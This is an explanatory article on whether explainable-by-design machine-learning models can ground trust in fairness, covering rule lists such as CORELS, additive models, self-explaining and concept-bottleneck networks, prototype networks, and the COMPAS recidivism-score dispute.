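# Explainable-by-Design Models as a Basis for Trust in Fairness

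## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

An explainable-by-design model is a machine-learning model built so that people can follow how it reaches its decisions. Machine-learning models find patterns in records of past cases and apply them to new ones, and organisations use them to screen job applicants, set insurance prices, select patients for extra care and decide who gets a loan. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that even experts cannot follow how an input leads to an output. Others can be as simple as a short list of rules. Advocates of explainable-by-design models hope that people who can see how a model decides will be able to trust it to treat men and women, or members of different ethnic groups, fairly.

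A lender that wants applicants to believe its model is fair can offer them three kinds of evidence. It can publish a model that they can read, or at least give each applicant an explanation with the decision. It can measure and report how often the model approves applicants from each group. Or it can supply a cryptographic proof, which lets anyone check a statement about the model (say, that approval rates for two groups differ by less than two percentage points) without seeing the model. Applicants need time and some skill to read the model. They need to trust whoever did the measuring to accept the reported rates, and they need to trust the mathematics and the data that went into the proof to accept it.

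In six sentences of *Verifiable Fairness*, Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel (2023) argue against relying on explainable models for trust in fairness. They start by observing that a fairness measurement does not earn trust by itself, because people also care who computed it, whether others can verify the computation, and whether anyone can appeal. After discussing explainable models, they then propose a cryptographic protocol for computing fairness measures on encrypted data.

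### The six sentences

The passage contains five separate claims:

- **Explainable models raise trust.** Providers might make a model "self-explaining" in order to increase trust in their products. The authors mention this as a motive and cite nothing for it.
- **Transparent designs are model-specific**, meaning that the explanation belongs to one kind of model, so that a lender that replaces the model loses the explanation or has to rebuild it. The source cited is FairLens, a method for auditing medical software.
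- **Transparent designs are scenario-specific**, meaning that what holds for one task, population or audience need not hold for another. The source is again FairLens, and the authors conclude that the approach "cannot be generalised".
- **No trusted authority verifies the explanations.** They cite nothing for this.
- **Disclosure exposes company assets.** The trained model, the datasets and the methods for turning raw records into model inputs all have commercial value, and competitors could exploit them. Again there is no citation.

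Toreini and colleagues do cite sources for the transparent approach itself, namely a survey of explanation methods and two papers on learning rule-based models. *Verifiable Fairness* came out of the workshops at ESORICS 2023, a computer-security conference in The Hague that September. The journal version, Toreini, Mehrnezhad and van Moorsel's *Fairness as a Service (FaaS)* (2023), followed in November. It reworks the protocol but repeats the six sentences almost word for word and adds no argument for them.

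The claims may still be true. Authors seldom argue at length in a related-work section, and these authors had something else to propose. But the passage only asserts the claims, so citing it doesn't provide evidence against explainable models.

Generality matters a great deal to someone designing an auditing service for any client with any model, as Toreini and colleagues were. It matters less to a lender that has one model and one body of applicants, and that could tolerate rewriting its explanation every few years. The complaints about verification and secrecy are more serious because addressing one makes the other worse. If nobody checks the explanation, applicants have to take the lender's word for it, but if the lender opens the model to anyone who wants to check, it gives the model away. A cryptographic proof is attractive mainly because it is meant to resolve this conflict.

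### Kinds of explanation

Toreini and colleagues treat "self-explaining", "transparent" and "explainable" as synonyms. But the survey they cite, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018), distinguishes reconstructing an explanation for an existing black box from the transparent box design problem, which it defines as "providing a model which is locally or globally interpretable on its own". A model is globally interpretable if a person can follow its whole logic to every possible outcome, and locally interpretable if a person can understand only the reasons for a particular decision.

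The formal definitions of the two tasks differ in which model makes the decisions. In transparent design, a learning procedure takes a dataset of past cases and their outcomes and returns a comprehensible predictor *c*, which makes the decisions and directly provides the explanation. With a black box *b*, the analyst builds a comprehensible predictor *c* as a stand-in, but *b* still makes the decisions. The analyst then has to check how well *c* imitates *b*, which Guidotti and colleagues call fidelity and measure by comparing the two sets of outputs. Suppose a stand-in agrees with the lender's black box on 95 applicants in 100. The five on whom they disagree could all belong to the same minority, and the overall score would not show it.

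Four terms follow from this division:

- A *transparent-by-design* model is one whose own structure a person can read and follow. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised examples.
- A *self-explaining* model gives an explanation with each prediction, and produces that explanation itself. Its inner workings may still be far too complicated to read.
- A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate method, which somebody applies after training the model.
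- A *model-agnostic* method works on any model, because it needs only the inputs and outputs.

The two best-known model-agnostic methods are both post-hoc. LIME runs the black box on many cases close to the one being explained and fits a simple linear model to the predictions, which might show why a bank refused someone a mortgage. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, to divide a prediction among the model's inputs.

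An explanation of any of these kinds is *faithful* if it describes what really produced the decision. Faithfulness is stricter than fidelity, since two models can give the same answers for different reasons. A transparent-by-design model has an advantage here because the rules a reader sees are the ones that produce the decision.

Those rules may still be hard for people to understand. Researchers usually estimate readability from a model's size, such as the depth of a tree, the number of rules, or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. Guidotti and colleagues call this a rough approximation. They found that none of the works they reviewed included real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation, and only a few accounted for the reader's expertise. A loan officer and a first-time borrower may not find the same list of rules equally readable.

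### What FairLens says about transparent models

Toreini and colleagues cite only one source for their objections to transparent designs, the preprint of *FairLens* (Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues, 2020). *FairLens* sets out to audit a system that predicts patients' future diagnoses. It treats the system as a commercial black box, looks for groups of patients whom the system serves badly, and uses a post-hoc, model-agnostic explainer to find out why. It does not discuss transparent-by-design models, and comes closest when it remarks that post-hoc explanation has drawn criticism but remains the only option for proprietary software.

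In the journal version of *FairLens*, the one Toreini and colleagues cite, Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues (2021) added a paragraph on transparent-by-design models, such as rule lists and additive models (whose users can plot the effect of each input separately). They call the approach "always ideal" but "not applicable in all scenarios", for two reasons. Transparent models struggle to match the accuracy of other models when a task has many possible answers, or several correct ones at once, as diagnosis does. And an outside auditor cannot redesign a company's finished, proprietary product.

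This gives some support to "scenario-specific", though in a different sense of the phrase. Panigutti and colleagues say that in some settings nobody can use a transparent model, not that a transparent model, once built, is good for only one setting. Neither of the obstacles they describe matters much for the lender, since a loan decision has two possible answers and the lender owns the model.

The citation gives even weaker support for "model-specific". Panigutti and colleagues do mention techniques "based on specific ML models", but they are describing post-hoc methods that need access to a black box's internal values, such as the gradients of an image classifier. Perhaps Toreini and colleagues ran neighbouring remarks together. An earlier survey that shares two authors with their paper would have been a better source. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and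 colleagues, 2020) classes the explanations that come with linear models and decision trees as model-specific, and contrasts them with LIME and Shapley values. So the claim has reasonable support as a classification, but neither paper examines how much of a burden this places on a lender in practice.

### Three measures of fairness

The lender's second offer was a measurement. Most measures in this literature compare groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which people judge unfair treatment. Write *A* = 1 for members of the protected group and *A* = 0 for everyone else. Let *Y* = 1 mean that an applicant would in fact repay, and *Ŷ* = 1 that the model approves the loan. In the form that Toreini and colleagues give in the survey, the three common measures are:

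- *Demographic parity*, or equal approval rates across groups: Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1).
- *Equal opportunity*, or equal approval rates among those who would repay: Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = 1) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = 1).
- *Equalised odds*, which adds equal approval rates among those who would not repay: Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for both *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

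*Verifiable Fairness* turns each equation into a ratio by dividing the left side by the right. A ratio of 1 means parity, and the distance from 1 shows how far the model is from parity.

An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. A thousand people from each group apply. In the majority group 600 would repay, and in the protected group 400 would. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 15% of those who would not, so equal opportunity and equalised odds hold exactly. But the model approves 540 + 60 = 600 people from the majority group and 360 + 90 = 450 from the protected group, so the demographic parity ratio is 0.60 / 0.45, or about 1.33.

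The conflict is general. Let *t* be the approval rate among people who would repay, *f* the rate among those who would not, and *r* the share of a group that would repay. The group's overall approval rate is *tr* + *f*(1 − *r*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their overall rates is (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *r*, which here is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. The gap is zero only if the groups repay equally often or the model approves people who would default as often as people who would repay. So a lender that calls its model "fair" tells people little unless it names the measure, and the survey counts at least 21 definitions.

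All three measures require only the model's decisions, each person's group and, for the last two, the true outcome. An auditor can therefore compute them for any model without examining its internal workings. The true outcomes are hard to get, because a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

A lender can still fail these tests after deleting the protected attribute from its data, because other inputs may act as proxies that carry information about the attribute without naming it. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that screened applicants to the medical school of St George's Hospital in London in the 1970s and 1980s. It had no field for ethnicity, but it inferred ethnicity and sex from surnames and places of birth, and it made women and ethnic minorities less likely to get an interview.

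### Trust and trustworthiness

The claim that explainable models raise trust is about people, while the claim that a model is fair is about the model. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019), draws this distinction by separating trust from trustworthiness. In that paper, trust is people's response to a technology or to the way its makers developed it, and a technology is trustworthy if it has properties that justify the trust.

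Toreini and colleagues take their account of trust from organisational research. In a standard model by Roger Mayer and colleagues, people look for three qualities in whoever they are asked to trust. *Ability* is competence in the particular domain, *benevolence* is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, and *integrity* is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. Later researchers added predictability. A loan applicant might accept that the lender's model is good at spotting defaulters (ability) but doubt that the lender cares about people like her (benevolence) or follows its own anti-discrimination policy when that costs money (integrity). Fairness falls mostly under benevolence and integrity, and Toreini and colleagues point out that with a black box, people can judge those only indirectly, through the company behind it. An explanation might give them more direct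 evidence.

The 2019 paper by Toreini and colleagues says little about whether explanations raise trust. It reports that Zachary Lipton, who wrote a much-cited analysis of what "interpretability" means, concludes that explainability increases trust, but it offers no measurements. The paper also gives grounds for caution. After a UK House of Lords committee spoke of a "crisis of trust" in science in 2000, institutions began teaching the public more science, on the assumption that distrust came from ignorance. Toreini and colleagues describe that approach as widely discredited, because people weigh what experts tell them against their own experience and values. A lender that expects trust to follow from a clear enough explanation makes much the same assumption.

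The lender also cannot infer trust from the number of applications it receives. The paper notes that people may use a service they distrust if they see no alternative, and someone who needs a mortgage may be in that position.

More trust is also not always better. If a reassuring explanation persuades applicants to trust a model that discriminates, they are worse off than if they had stayed suspicious. They need *warranted* trust, which rests on evidence that the model has the property they trust it to have. In the lender's case, that is a specific property, such as equal approval rates among applicants who would repay. A person can understand every rule in the model without knowing whether the model has that property.

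## How are models built to explain themselves?

Designers of transparent-by-design models keep the whole model small enough for a person to read. Self-explaining models are often neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through many layers of arithmetic. Their designers make each prediction pass through a step that people can inspect. In *XAI-P-T*, a short review of the field, Fouladgar and Främling (2020) warn that either design may make a model somewhat less accurate.

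### Rule lists and the CORELS algorithm

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user applies in order, stopping at the first one that fits. Anyone whom no rule fits gets a default prediction. Most methods for learning such lists are greedy, meaning that they add whichever rule looks best at the moment and do not search much further. The result may be accurate, but nobody can tell whether a better list exists. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presented CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best possible list of a certain kind and proves that it is the best.

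They tested it on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and tried to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. The county used COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula, and the news organisation ProPublica had published the data while investigating the score for racial bias. After dropping incomplete records, Angelino and colleagues had 6,907 people. One of the lists that CORELS found is short enough to print in full:

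1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Rule 1 does not apply to a hypothetical defendant, a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences, because she is neither male nor under 21. Rule 2 does apply, so the list predicts a new charge without using the remaining rules. The list also shows what would have changed the prediction. If she were 24, rule 2 would not apply, and three offences are too few for rule 3, so the list would predict no new charge.

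CORELS chooses among lists by giving each list *d* a score, and lower scores are better:

*R*(*d*) = *ℓ*(*d*) + *λK*

Here *ℓ*(*d*) is the share of training cases the list gets wrong, *K* is the number of rules before the default, and *λ* is the penalty for each rule. Angelino and colleagues set *λ* at 0.005 for most of their work on these defendants. Their training sets held about 6,200 people, so an extra rule had to remove more than 31 errors to be worth including.

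The algorithm also needs a stock of candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Angelino and colleagues supplied about 122, each combining at most two facts about a person. That may not sound like many, but people could arrange 122 conditions into roughly 25 billion different lists of five rules. CORELS avoids examining most of them through a method that computer scientists call branch and bound:

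1. It starts from an empty list and keeps a record of the best score so far.
2. It extends a partial list with each unused condition in turn. Each new rule predicts whichever outcome is more common among the training cases that reach it and fit it.
3. It adds up the errors that the partial list has already made, plus *λ* for each rule. Later rules cannot undo these errors, because a person who fits an earlier rule never reaches them. The total is therefore a lower bound: no list that begins this way can score better.
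4. If the lower bound is no better than the best score so far, it discards the partial list and every possible continuation.
5. It stops when no partial lists remain.

Suppose the best list so far scores 0.350, and a partial list of two rules already gets 34.5% of all cases wrong. The partial list's lower bound is 0.345 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.355, so CORELS can drop it, along with more than 1.6 million five-rule lists that begin with the same two rules.

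Further bounds speed up the search. For example, if two people have identical records but different outcomes, every list must get one of them wrong, so CORELS can count that error in advance. On the Broward County data, it found the best list in about a second and needed about a minute to prove that no better one existed. When Angelino and colleagues switched off the bound for identical records, the search had not finished after two hours.

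The proof is what they call a certificate of optimality. It establishes that no list built from the supplied conditions has a lower score on the training data, for the chosen *λ*. That is a useful thing to know, since a lender could otherwise always wonder if a little more effort would have produced a better list. But it is narrower than the word "optimal" might suggest:

- It covers only the supplied conditions. Angelino and colleagues replaced ProPublica's age bands with finer ones for young people, and other bands could produce a different winner.
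- It covers past cases only. To estimate accuracy on new people, they repeatedly trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the rest. CORELS averaged 66.5% and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between test groups.
- It treats all errors as equally bad, whether the list wrongly flags someone or wrongly clears them. It also doesn't show that the rules describe causes. Angelino and colleagues warn against using the models to make policy for these reasons.
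- It does not cover fairness, which is absent from the score, and the lists wrongly flag black defendants more often than white ones.

### Bayesian rule sets

Unlike a rule list, a rule set has no order. It makes a positive prediction if at least one rule fits, and a negative one otherwise. The re-arrest list also works as a set, because all three of its rules make the same prediction and their order doesn't affect the result.

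Bayesian methods for learning rule sets start from a prior, a statement of which sets are plausible before anyone looks at the data. The prior favours small sets of short rules. The algorithm then looks for the set with the highest probability given both the prior and the data, which is proportional to

Pr(data | rule set) × Pr(rule set).

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of two terms, one for how well the set fits the data and one for how simple it is. The prior therefore penalizes complexity much as *λK* does in CORELS. The two approaches differ mostly in how they search. Bayesian methods usually explore the possible sets partly at random, so they tend to find good ones but do not normally prove that nothing better exists.

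### Additive models

Rules have sharp edges: in the re-arrest list, a defendant's 24th birthday can change the prediction. An additive model replaces the rules with curves, one for each input, and adds up their values. For a lender estimating the probability *p* that an applicant will repay, the formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

The left side is the log-odds of repayment, a scale on which contributions can be added while the probability stays between 0 and 1. Each *f* is a curve for a single input, such as income. In a linear model, every curve is a straight line. An explainable boosting machine learns the shapes from the data. It cycles repeatedly through the inputs, building many tiny decision trees that each use only one input and correct a little of the remaining error. The income curve is the sum of all the trees for income. Some versions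 also include a few terms for pairs of inputs, which people can view as heat maps.

The user reads a curve by finding the applicant's value on the horizontal axis and the matching contribution on the vertical axis. For example, if the starting value *β*₀ is 0.4 and an applicant's income contributes −0.3, her years at the same address +0.2 and her two missed payments −0.9, the sum is −0.6, which corresponds to a 35% chance of repayment. If the curve for missed payments is at +0.6 for people who have missed none, a clean record would raise her total to 0.9 and her chance of repayment to 71%. The lender can give her the starting value and the three contributions as a complete account of the calculation.

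Doctors in about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use a model of a similar kind. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, go through it term by term. The model, PREDICT, estimates a patient's risk of heart disease or stroke over five years from 12 inputs and three interactions between them. It has separate versions for women and men, and most of its curves are straight lines. It first adds up the contributions into a total *η*, then converts the total into a risk:

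risk = 1 − *S*₀^exp(*η*)

*S*₀ is the probability that someone with a total of zero gets through five years without such an event. For women it is 0.9832, so a woman with average age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and baseline values for everything else, has a risk of 1.7%. Smoking multiplies exp(*η*) by 1.86, which raises her risk to 3.1%.

PREDICT also shows how a person can read a term correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. For women, taking medicine for high blood pressure multiplies exp(*η*) by 1.40. This is because doctors prescribe the medicine to people who are already at higher risk, not because it is harmful. The term accurately describes how the model calculates, but a patient who took it as medical advice might stop her treatment. Overlapping inputs can also mislead readers. If income and rent rise together, the learning algorithm can divide their shared contribution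 to the prediction between them in many ways, so a flat curve for rent would not show that rent is uninformative.

### Networks that weigh concepts

Rule lists and additive models work best when each input is meaningful on its own, such as income. Individual pixels in an x-ray are not, so designers have looked for ways to build explanations into neural networks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) groups these networks into five families, based on attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes or rules. It describes the research as fragmented, with designs that rely on intuition and suit particular tasks.

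One of the more general designs carries the name self-explaining neural network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, developed it from the ordinary linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Such a model is easy to read but rigid, because an extra thousand pounds of debt counts the same for everybody. They let the weights vary from case to case:

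*f*(*x*) = *θ*₁(*x*)*h*₁(*x*) + *θ*₂(*x*)*h*₂(*x*) + … + *θ*ₖ(*x*)*h*ₖ(*x*)

Here *x* is everything the model receives about a case. Each *h*ᵢ(*x*) is a concept, a number for how strongly some understandable feature is present, and *θ*ᵢ(*x*) is that concept's weight in this case, which a neural network computes. If the data is a table, the concepts can be its columns. A loan applicant might then learn that her income had a weight of 0.6, which counted in her favor, and that her debts had a weight of −1.1, which counted against her.

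The formula by itself achieves little. As Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out, without further constraints it is no more interpretable than any other deep network. The weight on debt could be −1.1 for one applicant and +0.4 for another who is almost identical, and neither applicant would learn much from her explanation. They therefore add a stability condition. For every case *x*₀ there must be a distance *δ* and a constant *L* such that, for every *x* closer to *x*₀ than *δ*,

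‖*θ*(*x*) − *θ*(*x*₀)‖ ≤ *L* ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*₀)‖.

The double bars denote the size of a change. When two cases are close together, their weights may differ by at most *L* times the difference in their concepts. The condition is weaker than it looks, because *L* can be any number. If the concepts are the raw inputs, most common neural networks satisfy it automatically for some large *L*. An explanation could change a thousand times faster than the applicant's circumstances and still meet the condition.

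Most of the practical work falls to a penalty during training. When the concepts are the raw inputs, the penalty is the size of

∇*f*(*x*) − *θ*(*x*).

The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) describes how the prediction actually responds to a small change in each input, while *θ*(*x*) is the response a reader would expect from the explanation. By the product rule, the gap between them is *x*₁∇*θ*₁(*x*) + … + *x*ₙ∇*θ*ₙ(*x*), which is the effect the inputs have by changing the weights. Shrinking this gap makes the model behave more like a linear model near each case. The designer decides how heavily to penalise the gap. Greater stability usually means lower accuracy, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola often found that a mild penalty improved accuracy.

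Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested the design on the ProPublica data, training it to predict the company's risk scores. It got 82.0% right, against 78.5% for logistic regression, a standard linear model. These figures are not comparable with the 66.5% for CORELS, because CORELS predicted new charges and because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed people whose label differed from that of most others with identical records. They then compared explanations for two people who differed only in whether the data recorded them as African American. The two explanations were consistent with each other when the penalty was used, and less stable without it. This is encouraging, but similar explanations do not guarantee equal treatment.

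A self-explaining neural network shows the user its concepts and their weights. This is an exact account of how the model combines them, since it multiplies and adds those numbers, but it doesn't show why the weights have the values they have. In a lender's model, an applicant's postcode could reduce the weight on her income while the weight on the postcode itself stayed close to zero. The penalty discourages such indirect effects for small changes in the inputs, but a postcode doesn't change by small amounts, so the penalty gives weaker protection in this case.

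The concepts can also be obscure in image models. The network learns them itself, and the user sees a few training images in which each concept is strongest. In a test on handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes and another a stylised 2, but people had to infer this from the examples.

### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid the guessing by having people choose the concepts in advance. Their main example is grading arthritis from knee x-rays. Radiologists already look for signs such as bone spurs and a narrow space between the bones, so the researchers selected ten of these signs and trained a network in two stages:

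*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The first stage, *g*, estimates the ten signs from the x-ray *x*. The second stage, *f*, produces the grade from those ten numbers alone, so the signs form a bottleneck through which any information from the image must pass to reach the grade. Training requires examples that experts have labelled with both the concepts and the final answer.

The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 3, the typical error (the root mean square error) was 0.42 to 0.44 for the three versions that Koh and colleagues trained, and 0.44 for an ordinary network. On a harder task, recognising 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best version was wrong 19.9% of the time and the ordinary network 17.5%.

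A radiologist using the model sees an estimate for each sign and can change any that look wrong. If the model has scored a smudge as a bone spur, she corrects that number and the second stage recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing estimates with the values radiologists had recorded, and correcting just two signs reduced the typical error to about 0.3. The same mechanism produces explanations such as "without the narrow joint space, the grade would have been lower". These explanations describe the model rather than the disease, since swelling might help predict arthritis without causing it, and correcting the swelling estimate would still change the grade.

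The radiologist can't see how the model gets from the x-ray to the ten signs. She can see that it has detected a bone spur, for example, but not what in the x-ray led to that estimate. She can't easily interpret the knee model's second stage either, because it is a small neural network. The bird model's second stage is a simple weighted sum. When Koh and colleagues used a weighted sum in the knee model too, its accuracy barely changed, but corrections by experts helped less, and the researchers could not explain why.

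The labels can also be inaccurate. Koh and colleagues trained one version with very little pressure to match the radiologists' signs. Supplying the true values then made its grades slightly worse, because its numbers no longer quite matched their labels. Letting a network find its own concepts does not solve this problem. Koh and colleagues trained a self-explaining neural network on the same x-rays and tried to recover the ten signs from its internal values. The typical error was 0.68, no better than for an ordinary network, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

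### Prototype networks

People often justify a classification by comparison, for example by saying that a bird's head looks like a woodpecker's. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, a network that makes its predictions from such comparisons. It learns ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, and each prototype corresponds to a patch of a training photograph.

Given a new photograph, an ordinary image network first converts it into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and describes each patch *z* with a list of numbers. ProtoPNet then compares every patch with every prototype *p* and keeps the best match:

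similarity = max over *z* of log[(‖*z* − *p*‖² + 1) / (‖*z* − *p*‖² + *ε*)]

The distance ‖*z* − *p*‖ is small when the two lists of numbers are alike, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The closer the best match, the higher the similarity. The network then multiplies the similarities by weights and adds up the results for each species.

During training, Chen and colleagues first let the prototypes vary freely, then replace each one with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so they can show it to the user as a piece of a real picture. They also push the weights between each prototype and the other species towards zero, so that the network rarely identifies a bird by ruling out other species.

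In one example, ProtoPNet correctly identifies a red-bellied woodpecker. The user sees a box around the bird's head next to the head of a woodpecker from the training photographs, with a similarity score of 6.5. Another box matches the bird's wing to a wing from those photographs, with a score of 4.4. These scores are part of the calculation that identifies the bird, not a later reconstruction. ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same image network without prototypes, depending on which network it used.

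The user does not see why the two heads count as similar. The image network computes the distance between them from unlabeled numbers, so the match could depend on the red crown, the shape of the beak or the texture of the photograph. A lender could build the same kind of model to compare applicants with past borrowers. An applicant would then learn which borrower she resembled, but not necessarily in what respect.

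### What counts as inherently explainable?

Researchers agree that short rule lists are inherently explainable, but not on which other models qualify. The list of readable models in the survey by Guidotti and colleagues is based largely on convention. Chen and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's reasoning process as transparent because the model actually uses its comparisons to make the prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola more modestly call their model interpretable around each case but not as a whole. The disagreement is about whether a model qualifies if people can follow only the last part of its computation.

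Merry and colleagues take the stricter view. They complain that the usual standard amounts to "we know it when we see it", which no regulator can audit. In December 2025 they proposed a test to replace it. Someone first draws the model as a graph, with points for inputs and operations and arrows showing where each result goes, and then explains the graph piece by piece. Each explanation needs a hypothesis about what the piece does, in language the intended audience understands, and evidence that the hypothesis is correct. The evidence can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the piece and observing what changes.

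A model passes if its explanation meets two requirements:

- *Structural coverage*: a valid explanation covers every point in the graph.
- *Compositional coverage*: wherever pieces join, a further explanation covers how they combine, until a final one covers the whole model from inputs to output.

For instance, someone might know exactly how a model scores age and blood pressure without knowing whether it adds or multiplies the two scores.

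Small linear models are explainable by design because each input has a weight and the contributions add up. Decision trees are too, because every path from top to bottom is a rule and each case follows exactly one path. The rule list for predicting re-arrest qualifies for nearly the same reason, since the first rule that fits a case decides the prediction. An explainable boosting machine with a dozen curves should also qualify.

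The networks in this section are harder to explain completely. A concept bottleneck names the concepts in the middle of the computation, but a complete explanation would also have to cover the image network that estimates them. ProtoPNet leaves the computation before its comparisons unexplained, and a self-explaining neural network leaves the computation of its weights unexplained. These partial explanations can still be useful, since a radiologist may only need to know which signs the model has detected. But someone who wants to rule out the use of a proxy for race also needs to know about the unexplained part.

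The test ultimately depends on human judgement about what a particular audience finds enlightening. Merry and colleagues discuss a linear model with 10,000 inputs, which most people would not call explainable. An analyst can describe every weight and truthfully say that the model sums all 10,000 contributions. Merry and colleagues concede that this explanation is formally complete, but reject it because it would not help most audiences understand anything. A model could therefore pass the test for the lender's statisticians and fail it for its applicants. Merry and colleagues accept this subjectivity, and argue that scientific communities also set their own standards of evidence.

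Merry and colleagues' argument against dense neural networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, is weaker. They calculate that a small network with 336 connections contains 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, possible sets of connections, which they consider far too many to search for meaningful parts. But a search can succeed without checking every candidate. CORELS discards most of its candidates unexamined, and researchers who study the inner workings of networks do not check every subset either. Merry and colleagues also say that their test is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it might still be explainable. They can therefore conclude at most that nobody has an obvious way to divide dense networks into meaningful parts.

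Merry and colleagues stress that a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong", because the evidence for explainability concerns how the model behaves, not whether it matches the world. By the same reasoning, a lender's model could be inherently explainable and still discriminate openly.

To show that the test works in practice, they wrote a full explanation of PREDICT, with 12 pieces for the inputs, four for groups of inputs and one for the whole. They drafted it with generative AI, checked it by hand and suggested that their readers were now acting as verifiers. Checking the explanation does reveal mistakes. The hypothesis about smoking gives the extra risk for ex-smokers as 15–25%, but the evidence directly below it gives 8–9%. The explanation also says that diabetes multiplies a 40-year-old woman's risk by 2.0, but the coefficients printed beside it give about 2.5. Under the test's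 rules, both pieces are invalid until corrected. They are easy to correct only because the model's coefficients are public and anyone can redo the calculations.

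## Can you tell whether a model is fair by reading it?

You can only partly tell whether a model is fair by reading it. You can find out whether it uses sex or race as an input, what other inputs it uses, and which facts about a person would change the result. But you can't find out how often it approves people from each group, because that also depends on who applies.

### The case for readable models

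In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop CORELS, makes the best-known argument for models that people can read. She objects to using a black box for decisions such as bail and parole and then adding a post-hoc explanation. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, so an explanation that people need alongside a black box must be wrong somewhere, and nobody can be sure where.

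An explanation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race, which is correlated with both in Rudin's data. A post-hoc method could therefore imitate such a model quite well with a rule that predicts arrest for black people, although the model contains no such rule. Rudin concludes that possible bias can be "much easier to detect and debate" in a readable model.

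Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the secret risk score that Broward County used. It requires more than 130 facts about each defendant, and she points out that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. The score also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account separately, but she suspects that many of them don't know the score leaves it out. They could see this if the formula were public. Judging by the documentation, she thinks the formula would be fairly easy to read, so COMPAS may be a black box only because it is a trade secret.

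In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He noticed the error afterwards but couldn't get the decision changed, because without the formula he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. With the three-rule CORELS list, he could have redone the calculation in a minute. Rudin, Wang and Coker regard this ability to check one's own result as a kind of fairness in itself, whatever the error rates of different groups.

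But a readable formula doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. The same paper mentions a Californian defendant whose criminal history somebody mistyped into a very simple scoring system. He went free before his trial and murdered a bystander.

### Ten years of argument about COMPAS

Secrecy also made it harder to settle whether COMPAS was fair to black defendants. In May 2016 ProPublica compared people's scores with whether police arrested them again within two years. It counted scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as high risk. The error rates, as Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives them, were very different:

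| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. According to *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017), the company and others showed that the score was equally accurate for both groups. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains that the score does not use race as an input, and that black and white defendants who score 8 are equally likely to be arrested again. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected an error in ProPublica's data, which changed the re-arrest rates, but black defendants still had a much higher rate of false alarms, so the dispute was not simply the result of a miscount.

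Secrecy did more damage in ProPublica's second argument. ProPublica fitted a regression to the scores and found that black defendants scored higher than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history. The regression assumed that the score falls with age in a straight line, as Northpointe's documentation also describes. Rudin, Wang and Coker doubted this. They looked at the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history, and reasoned that these should show the effect of age alone. These lowest scores followed a bent line that fell fastest among the young.

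They then subtracted the effect of age and tried to predict the rest of each score. Adding race to the other information barely improved the predictions. With one method, the typical error fell from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. But they could not verify this, because the public data omits the answers to the 22 questions about work, education and drug use that are used to calculate the scores.

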